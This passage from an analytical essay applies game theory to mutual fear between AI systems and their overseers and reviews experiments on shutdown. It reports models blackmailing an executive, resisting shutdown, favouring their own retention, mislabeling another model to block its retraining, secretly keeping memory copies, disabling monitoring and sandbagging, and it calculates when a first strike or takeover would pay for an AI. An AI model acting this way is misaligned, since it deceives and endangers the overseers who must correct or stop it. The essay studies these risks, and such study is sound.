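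Because copies of a model share goals, one copy's behaviour is also evidence about the others. Suppose overseers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is hostile, and one copy then does something that looks like an attack. If a hostile model's act would always look like an attack and a harmless model's would one time in ten, the estimate rises to 34 per cent for every copy. In the example with the gentler slope, if the AI knew of this change, the overseers' chance of striking would rise from 12.5 to about 34 per cent. A new version trained differently would inherit only some of this suspicion, and only some of the trust that an older version had earned.

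Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two peaceful sides eventually learn to trust each other if both can see every time one misreads the other. If only the side that misread knows what it thought it saw, they can stay in conflict permanently, because each mistakes the other's defensive reaction for unprovoked hostility. Overseers who told an AI what had alarmed them would give it a chance to recognise their reaction as a mistake.

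Conflict can leave people suspicious after it ends. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a finding by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti that exposure to ethnic conflict in Uganda in the early 2000s reduced people's general trust in others. Overseers who had lived through one serious incident might likewise start with a higher estimate of the chance that any later model is hostile.

Differences among overseers can raise the AI's estimate of the risk of being shut down. If a company, a regulator, a court and a government could each order a shutdown, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being determined to do so, the AI would face about a 19 per cent risk. If at least two of them had to agree, the risk would be about 1.4 per cent. Such a rule would reassure the AI, but it would reduce safety somewhat by slowing the response to a real takeover.

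### How far models of states carry over

Baliga and Sjöström assume that each player knows its own aims. An AI may not know what goals its training gave it, and a company may not know what its board would decide in a crisis. They also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of player is. States can base those beliefs on a long record of how other states have behaved, but no comparable record exists for capable AI systems. If an AI and its overseers started with different beliefs, the multiplier condition would not be enough to determine whether fear would spread.

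In the 2004 model, a player also cannot infer anything about its opponent's aims from its own. That assumption is doubtful for an AI, because its overseers produced it. An AI that found it had goals nobody intended could infer that its training had gone wrong, and that its overseers would have good reason to shut it down if they found out. Baliga and Sjöström show that a link between the two sides' aims can intensify fear, because nearly hostile players then think a hostile opponent more likely. A very strong link can have the opposite effect, because it leaves each side with little doubt about the other.

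Even for states, the historical evidence is hard to interpret. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Russia's long effort to control the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean could have come from fear or greed. Their models show that doubt can drive rational players into conflict, but not how often it has.

The arming model may fit precautions better than attacks. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a large first-strike advantage can turn the decision to go to war into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side attacks for gain and doubt no longer matters. Precautions usually offer less to gain. An AI might hide a copy of itself, or its overseers might secretly prepare to delete it, and either would alarm the other side if discovered. Fear could therefore spread through precautions well before either side neared its tipping probability for a strike.

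## Estimating how an AI reacts to the threat of shutdown

Whether fear can build up between an AI and its overseers depends partly on whether the AI becomes more likely to act against them when it expects to be shut down. Testing this requires comparing the same system under higher and lower threat of shutdown, because a model that behaves badly under a high threat might behave just as badly under a low one, in which case the threat isn't the cause.

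Most experiments so far have tested for blackmail, deceit or interference with an off switch. None gave a model a realistic chance of seizing control, so they measure milder behavior than the strikes in the earlier examples.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. Each model had an ordinary business task, and the emails it read showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

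Anthropic also ran versions without the threat. When nobody planned to replace the model and the firm still supported its goal, the models almost never did anything harmful. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the firm's plans and the model's goal was enough on its own to change this. Harm caused by the goal conflict alone counts toward the AI's baseline chance of attack, because reassuring the AI about its future would not prevent it.

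If a model's rate of blackmail rises from about zero with no threat to 80 per cent when shutdown looks certain, its average reaction slope is 0.8. A standoff with that model would be stable as long as the overseers' slope stayed below 1.25. But the model could have the same average slope whether it did nothing until shutdown seemed 60 per cent likely or reacted strongly to the first hint. Runs that set the chance of shutdown at 10, 30 and 50 per cent would help to distinguish these patterns.

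The 80 per cent figure is probably also too high an estimate for ordinary use. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. An AI that could appeal to a manager would presumably resort to blackmail less often. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

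### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance more directly. Its researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In Palisade's first trials, Claude and Gemini models had nearly always complied.

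A test of shutdown resistance can't have a version without the threat, because a model can't resist a shutdown that nobody has announced. But researchers can make the shutdown seem more serious. Models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, which is some evidence that a greater threat produces a stronger reaction.

By contrast, resistance disappeared when two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, told three leading models that the shutdown was happening so that a more capable system could wipe and replace them. Their message described a permanent end, as Palisade's did, but it also gave a reason. An explanation may therefore affect these models' behavior more than how much they stand to lose. If so, overseers who have to retire a system should tell it why.

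### Judging one's own replacement

A gentler experiment covers more models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered 1,000 questions twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor, with the same test scores both times. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the successor.

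Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 78 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models in the incumbent's role often invented switching costs, which they dismissed in the successor's role. The inconsistency was greatest when the successor was less than two percentage points better, and it shrank as the gap grew.

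Some of this may be ordinary self-promotion. Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge as outsiders with no stake in the result. At small gaps, one OpenAI model made mostly the same choices as an outsider and as the incumbent, so much of its inconsistency there must have come from favoring the successor when it played that role. Across all the models, however, the successor's choices were closer to the outsider's. In the most biased models, the departures from the outsider's choices came mainly from the incumbent.

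Migliarini and colleagues then changed what two versions of one Qwen model knew about the replacement.

| Statement added to the instructions | Inconsistent answers, standard version | Inconsistent answers, version that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% |
| The successor is a competitor | 81% | 39% |
| The successor is a fine-tuned version of the current model | 68% | 17% |
| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
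| Put the company's interests above your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The results suggest that both versions object less to a successor that resembles them. The effect of calling the successor a competitor is too small to rely on, since the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs of the same test.

These models only gave advice. A manager can overrule a biased recommendation, and an AI's argument for its own survival is not an attack. The experiment is more useful for showing how widely models differ. GPT-5.1's rate was 20 per cent, a third of its successor's, so an assessor cannot assume that a new version will react like the previous one.

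A low rate can also have an undesirable cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared under its own name, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse published scores. Such a model is unlikely to resist shutdown, but it might also let an intruder shut it down.

### Why the models resist

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model's choice to keep running does not show that it has a motive to survive. The reason for the choice matters to an assessor mainly because it determines when the model will resist shutdown and what would make it stop resisting.

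Confused instructions explain much of the resistance in Palisade's test. Palisade told the models to finish the problems but at first did not tell them to allow the shutdown. When it added that instruction, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Clearer wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67 per cent, and an instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced it to 2 per cent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports resistance of about 90 per cent in Grok 4 even under a strong instruction, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is probably more reliable because it gives the results for each wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the remaining resistance in the three models they tested just by explaining which command to use to comply.

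Some models may resist shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1 per cent. Palisade's researchers suspect that training contributes to this resistance, because rewarding models for right answers may teach them to work around obstacles. An AI that resists in order to finish its task would be most likely to do so partway through, so its overseers could reduce the danger by waiting until it had finished.

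However, the assigned task cannot explain everything. Migliarini and colleagues told some models that the system in use was more likely to write malicious or insecure code than its successor, which was otherwise as capable. Anyone concerned only with the company's interests would have recommended switching to the successor, yet the six models tested gave inconsistent answers 31 to 78 per cent of the time. They seem to have favoured whichever system they were playing, which could be self-preservation or simply loyalty to a role.

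*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using tools to act on its own, so in a dramatic office scenario it reverted to what it had learned from stories about AI. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

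*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on short examples in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In longer conversations, the model then argued against its own shutdown, pointing to unfinished work and the knowledge that would be lost. In one of these, it pleaded its case clearly but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

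A model that is acting out a story can still do harm, because any emails it sends in character are real. But the acting affects the estimate of the slope, since such a model might react strongly to a threat that resembles a film plot and ignore the same threat in a routine maintenance notice. An assessor should therefore test both framings.

A model may also act to protect another model, which self-preservation cannot explain. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had models label another AI that had refused an instruction as compliant or non-compliant. The models learned that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining that removed the refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven out of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. When a "compliant" label would lead to the retraining instead, no model gave the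 wrong label in any of the 30 runs.

The comparison is unusually clean because only the consequences changed. It shows that some recent models, when examining another model, will deceive people to prevent its forced retraining. But nothing threatened the examiners themselves, and they may have acted because they agreed with the other model's refusal. Overseers who plan to retrain one system might therefore have to consider how other systems will react, especially if those systems do the monitoring.

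### What the newest models do

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a blackmail rate of zero in the original test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The later models reached zero without that training, which is better evidence of a real change, though their training data may have included published accounts of the test.

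Other developers' models give more cause for concern. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was running an online account under instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the shutdown came, it first saved a copy of its memory in a public place, and after its operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. This behavior was alarming, but it was a precaution rather than an attack. The researchers were searching for failures, and a single transcript cannot show how common this failure is.

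Newer models are also better at recognising tests, or at least more inclined to suspect them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, reports that it improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but mentioned far more often that it might be in a test. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra says that test awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the same card as saying that OpenAI would probably not notice if the model secretly underperformed.

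In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because break-ins during security exercises had made it less certain. Those break-ins had nothing to do with any threat of shutdown, so the revision is a reason to assume a higher baseline chance of harm, but not a sharper rise in that chance as the threat of shutdown grows.

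An AI can behave very differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the 2025 study, Claude was much more likely to blackmail the executive when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. In a later experiment cited by Lynch and colleagues, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. The effect is not universal. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not.

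### Striking first in a simulated crisis

In all the shutdown tests, somebody had already decided to replace the model or switch it off. The tests show how a model responds once that decision has been made, but not whether it would attack on suspicion alone. Simulated wars come closer to testing this, but the models in them play national leaders and have nothing of their own at stake.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against themselves. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, and occasionally a simulated accident replaced a move with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

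In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time any model did so deliberately in the tournament. In another game of the same scenario, Claude, playing against Gemini, reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. In a third game, GPT-5.2 issued a final nuclear warning, which Gemini had expected to be only a threat, but an accident turned it into all-out war.

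Language models can reason their way into a first strike, but they can also recognise the spiral of reciprocal fear and hold back from striking. Recognising the spiral does not guarantee restraint. In a different scenario, Claude described the same kind of spiral and then escalated sharply because it thought backing down would invite challenges from every other rival.

A handful of games is too few to estimate how often any of this happens. The first-strike scenario also had a deadline, and deadlines alone may make models more aggressive. On Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The difference is still a good reason to test whether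 a model reacts more strongly to a shutdown at a fixed time than to one with no date.

### What an assessor can estimate

The baseline chance of attack is the easiest figure to put an upper bound on, given enough runs. If a model does nothing harmful in 20 calm runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is about the overseers' tipping probability in the earlier example. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes roughly 300 runs without harmful behaviour. Even a rate that low creates a substantial overall risk if the AI often meets such situations.

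The reaction slope is harder to estimate. Published results are compatible with slopes from nearly zero for some recent Claude models to almost 1 for several models from 2025, and changing the instructions can move the same model most of the way from one to the other. An assessor has to measure the slope separately for each version, under the instructions that version will have. The test should vary the stated chance of shutdown across several values, keep everything else the same, and give the model a harmless way to object. It should also include cases where the overseers are only considering a shutdown, since that is when preemption would happen.

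Almost nothing is known about how models react to a small risk of shutdown over a long period. The tests present an immediate threat, usually a shutdown within the day or the next few steps. Saklakov's calculations concern an AI that faces perhaps a 1 per cent risk at every step and weighs it against a long future. A test lasting an afternoon cannot show whether a model that resorts to blackmail an hour before a shutdown would ignore a risk spread over two years or use the time to prepare.

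The greatest uncertainty is whether a model would behave the same way when the stakes are real. If a model takes harmful action in 2 per cent of test runs, believes the scenario is real in only one run in ten, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then its rate of harmful action when it believes the threat is 20 per cent. But if the model misbehaves only because it recognises the scenario as staged and plays along, its rate in real use could be far below 2 per cent. An assessor can narrow this range by sorting the runs by whether the model believed the threat was real, as far as its reasoning reveals this.

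Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to the middle of 2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues doubt that research on the most dangerous behaviour can ever provide such grounds responsibly, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI would seize control would have to give it a real opportunity to do so.

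## Estimating how human overseers react to the threat of takeover

Researchers can test fear in people more directly than in AI systems. They can pay volunteers real money, pair them in a game where attacking earns nothing, and count how many attack anyway.

### Games in which fear is the main reason to attack

Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published a game about preemptive attack in 2013. As Simunovic explains in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, two players who know nothing about each other must each decide whether to press a red button before time runs out. Each starts with 1,500 yen, and if neither presses, both keep it all. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen and disables the other's button, so a player can't make money by attacking someone who would have waited.

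Almost half the players pressed the button when both players in a pair had one, but only 1 in 26 did when just one player had it. A player who wanted to hurt the other could have done so more safely in the one-button version, so fear probably caused most of the attacks in the two-button version. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports these figures and a repeat of the experiment with 176 Japanese students, who played for smaller stakes. In the repeat, 19 per cent pressed (30 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women). Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, tested 140 students in China, and 57 per cent attacked when both players could.

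Schelling's general rule gives a tipping probability for each version, assuming that if both players press in the Japanese games, each is equally likely to have pressed first. In the Chinese game, a player who pressed second lost no more than one who pressed first.

| Version | Starting sum | Cost of pressing | Loss if attacked while waiting | Tipping probability | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
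| Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013 | 1,500 yen | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | About 50% |
| Japanese repeat, 2017 | 1,000 yen | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 150 coins | 10 coins | 100 coins | 10% | 57% |

More people attacked in the versions where less fear was enough to justify attacking, as Schelling's rule predicts. The three experiments had different players, so they cannot prove that the payoffs caused this pattern, and the attack rate was only about 30 per cent in a second experiment from 2013.

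The players' fear was sometimes justified. If half of all players press in the 2013 game, a player earns 1,175 yen on average by pressing and 1,000 by waiting. In the 2017 version, far fewer players pressed. Those who waited earned about 904 yen and those who pressed about 861, so the players who pressed were more afraid than they needed to be.

These results also give a rough estimate of people's reaction slope. If the players in 2013 correctly guessed that half of their opponents would attack, a 50-point rise in danger raised their own rate of attack by 46 points, so their average slope was about 0.9. A standoff between people like these and an AI would be stable only if the AI's slope were below about 1.1.

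The same calculation gives only about 0.4 for the Chinese students, because 32 per cent of them attacked even when the other player had no button. The instructions described the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which may have led some players to press it without considering whether they were in danger.

Liu and colleagues then added a blue button. Pressing it cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both players could attack, 46 per cent pressed it, 41 per cent waited and 13 per cent attacked. Most earlier attackers seem to have attacked for safety rather than to make the other player lose. Overseers who can suspend an AI or cut off its access may likewise do so before deleting it.

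### What happens over many rounds

A standoff with an AI would last longer than a minute, so experiments with many rounds are relevant. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round a player could strike, which wiped out the other's earnings, cut their future income and removed their ability to strike back. The study found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared that the other player would, and up to 80 per cent of them struck.

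In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons and recruited 228 students in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could buy a "rocket" for 1 dollar. For 1.50 dollars, a player with more rockets could destroy the other's savings and nine-tenths of the other's future income. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. Arming and striking cost money and earned none, so players who cared only about money, and knew this of each other, would have done neither.

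| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Same head start, and the players can trade | 26 | 27% |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and the leader struck at once in nine of them. Hiding the rockets made striking a gamble, and players mostly stopped, although they still spent about as much on weapons. In the version with a head start and no trade, nine of the 30 stronger players struck in the first round, before the weaker player had done anything.

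This seems to contradict Chassang and Padro i Miquel's conclusion that fear is most dangerous between equals. But in the rocket game, unlike their model, the weaker player could overtake the stronger one within a round. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in the unequal pairs came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while most of the peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. Overseers who are ahead of an AI but expect it to catch up are in the more dangerous position. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) similarly found that declining powers in a bargaining game attacked rising ones less often when the expected shift in strength was smaller.

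### What changes when the opponent is an AI

People do not seem to be more suspicious of AI partners in general. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could chat with their partner every round. Forty per cent cooperated unconditionally with an AI, against 15 per cent with another person. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people made similar choices whether their partner was labelled "AI" or "human". But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people became less trusting, cooperative and fair once they knew they were playing against GPT.

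None of these is a first-strike game, and the AI could do no lasting harm in any of them. They show how people treat an AI they assume is harmless, which is probably how most overseers treat an AI most of the time.

Speed matters more. In the 2013 button game, the tipping probability is 18 per cent if each player has an even chance of pressing first. If a person could always press before the AI, it would fall to 10 per cent. If the AI were always faster, pressing would never help, because the AI's attack would land first. Overseers who expect the AI to be faster therefore have little reason to strike during a crisis, but a strong reason to strike before one starts.

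Overseers also decide in groups, and they may face many copies of one system. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier experiments which found that belonging to a group makes people greedier and facing a group makes them more afraid. Both effects would make a company's leaders quicker to strike than a student alone at a computer.

### Who can stop a system

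Software often makes the first decision about how to respond. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that detects models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a false alarm ends only one task, the program can act on fairly weak evidence.

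The company's leaders decide whether to withdraw a whole model, and the law supports whatever they choose. Salib and Goldstein cite a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stop them. Neither measure specifies how much evidence of danger should lead to a shutdown.

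If a system escaped the company's computers, governments would have to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

They would have had few good options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly:

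- An electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion would damage electronics that people depend on as well as those the AI was using.
- A global internet shutdown would cut off everyone who relies on the network. It might not even be possible, according to a summary by the news site 112.ua, because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes.
- A specialised AI sent to hunt the rogue one might behave unpredictably, and the rogue AI might turn it to its own use.

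Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the findings: none of the three is reliable, and each could do catastrophic collateral damage.

Such losses raise the tipping probability. In the invented example of peace and war, the overseers lose 20 points from a needless shutdown and 700 from failing to stop a real attack, so they would strike at a risk of 2.8 per cent. If the only way left to strike would lose them 500 points if needless, and nothing else changed, they would wait until the risk reached about 42 per cent. Overseers should therefore be much slower to act against an escaped system than against one they can still switch off.

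### How quickly overseers notice

Overseers can react only to what they notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins during its security exercises.

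One case shows how slow the process can be. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic may have noticed the tip sooner, since the 81 days include the time it took to investigate and report the case.

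More serious incidents have also lasted for days or gone unnoticed for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January break-in that came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

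These delays probably understate the problem, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. On the other hand, a company watching for a takeover might well miss a false tip that went to a spam folder. An attempted takeover would probably leave more traces, though a capable AI would try harder to hide them.

### Do people overreact or underreact?

Salib and Goldstein expect owners to switch off a misaligned system readily, because they keep the benefit of replacing it while others share the risk of retaliation. Besides wasting work, a system left running might offer itself to a competitor in exchange for computing power or some freedom, or persuade its owner to pursue projects that serve the system's goals.

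The same division of benefits and risks can also keep a dangerous system running. A company earns the income from a profitable model, while most of the harm from a takeover would fall on other people. Suppose the overseers in the invented example counted only a tenth of the harm from a takeover or a fight. They would then lose 70 points instead of 700 if they failed to stop an attack, and their tipping probability would rise from 2.8 to 22 per cent. Whether the company shuts a system down too quickly or too slowly depends on whether it has a better model ready.

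Some people inside the industry think commercial pressure already outweighs safety concerns. Salib and Goldstein themselves report that much of OpenAI's team working on the alignment of advanced systems quit in May 2024, arguing that the company had gone back on its commitments to safety research. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model heavily for its own work even though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It said it did so because it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals. That judgement may have been sound, but the decision does not fit the prediction that owners will turn off even a moderately misaligned system.

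After the October findings, Anthropic chose something closer to the blue button. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access in its internal evaluations and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. But an AI with its own goals might not consider retraining mild.

The students in the button games seem far more willing to attack than these companies, but attacking cost the students only 7 to 10 per cent of their money. Withdrawing a leading model would cost a company much more, so the games are a better guide to how overseers behave when they can replace a system cheaply.

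### Which mistake is likelier

Overseers of the newest and most profitable systems are more likely to shut them down too late than to do so needlessly. These systems cost the most to withdraw, their owners bear only part of the risk, and the incidents of 2026 show that misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. They are also the systems most likely to be powerful enough to take over. Needless shutdown is more likely for older models, which a company can profitably replace even if they have done nothing wrong. A frightening incident could quickly make overseers of the newest systems too hasty as well, but the evidence for this comes from students playing games for small sums of money.

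An AI learns from needless shutdowns that behaving well does not keep it safe. Suppose it learns that one in five false alarms about earlier models ended in deletion. If it expects five false alarms about itself, its total risk of deletion is 67 per cent, just enough to make the AI in the earlier example strike first. Routine retirements have a similar effect if the AI cannot tell them from shutdowns prompted by an alarm.

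Overseers who are slow to shut an AI down give it less reason to fear an immediate strike but a better chance of taking over successfully. With the patience assumed in Saklakov's example, an AI facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before a takeover that carried no losses was worth attempting. If slow detection raised its chance from 40 to 55 per cent, it would attack even though it was no more afraid than before.

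Slow detection also makes it harder for overseers to reassure an AI that has already broken a rule. If an AI broke a rule in July and its overseers had said nothing by September, the AI could not conclude that they had decided to overlook the violation, because they might not have noticed it yet.

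## Making a first strike less worthwhile

Two sides that distrust each other can still be fairly safe if neither would gain by striking first. Armour would have given the burglar and the householder this kind of safety. Schelling reasoned the same way about armed powers, arguing that the balance between them is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

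Schelling therefore judged weapons by whether they would survive an attack. He thought that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. He even doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with undetectable missile submarines. An enemy who feared losing its missiles might fire them first, so the United States could benefit if the enemy's missiles were safe too.

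### Giving up some capacity for surprise

A side can also gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attack. If *Q* is the chance that a surprise attack succeeds, Schelling's earlier limit on the baseline chance of attack, *P* < 1 − *h*, becomes

*P* < 1 − *Qh*.

Suppose that *h*, the value of a successful surprise, is 0.8 and each side has a 30 per cent baseline chance of attacking. If surprise always works, *Q* is 1 and the limit is 20 per cent, so both sides strike and get nothing. If surprise works four times in five, *Q* is 0.8 and the limit rises to 36 per cent, so both can hold back. Each can then expect a payoff of 0.49, allowing for the risk of an accidental attack. With these figures, peace is possible whenever *Q* is below 0.875.

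The condition assumes that both sides are equally good at surprise. If only one side's chance of success falls from 100 to 80 per cent, its tipping probability under Schelling's general rule rises from 20 to 31 per cent, because it has less to gain by striking. The other side's tipping probability also rises, from 20 to 24 per cent, because it risks less by waiting.

Limiting surprise can also remove the incentive to attack for gain. If winning is worth 1.2, a side whose surprise attacks always succeed will strike even when it feels safe. If they succeed only half the time, an attack is worth 0.6, and the side will hold back as long as its risk of being attacked is below 40 per cent. Schelling compared such limits to the padlocks that two wary business partners each keep on the same vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot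 do business.

### Why an AI cannot have the same protection

Schelling wanted both sides' forces to be safe from attack. For an AI, the nearest equivalent would be copies running on computers that its overseers could not reach. Such an AI would have no reason to fear shutdown, but its overseers could not stop it if its goals turned out to be dangerous.

The American and Soviet governments could leave each other's missiles alone because each could deter an attack by threatening to destroy the other's cities. Neither was responsible for correcting the other's faults, whereas human overseers are responsible for correcting an AI system's faults. Overseers also cannot punish a system that is out of their reach.

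In the invented example of peace and war, the overseers get 100 from peace and −1,000 from a surprise takeover. If they face a 5 per cent chance of a takeover and have no way to stop it, their expected payoff from leaving the AI alone is 45. An off switch that would survive the attack and limit the damage to −400 raises that payoff to 75.

The overseers' means of stopping the AI therefore serve the same purpose as Schelling's protected bombers. Overseers with a reliable off switch can risk waiting to check an alarm. In the example, their tipping probability rises from 2.8 to 17 per cent when the payoff from being surprised improves from −1,000 to −400.

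Having several off switches can make a first strike much less likely to succeed. Schelling imagined a country that needed 100 missiles to survive an attack, against an enemy whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying one. To leave the country with too few, the enemy would need just over 200 missiles if the country began with 200, but more than 2,400 if it began with 800. Similarly, suppose an AI has an even chance of disabling any one off switch. If there are five and they fail independently, it has a 3 per cent chance of disabling them all. If all five depend on the same login system, the AI may be able to disable them by breaking that system alone.

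### Making a takeover less likely to succeed

Limiting an AI's access to passwords, money and outside computers lowers its payoff from striking. In the example, the AI gets 60 from service, 50 from striking first, 10 from fighting back against a shutdown, and nothing if it waits and its overseers strike. These figures would fit an AI that values freedom at 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 10 per cent chance if it fights back. If better security cut those chances to 30 and 5 per cent, its tipping probability would rise from 50 to 86 per cent.

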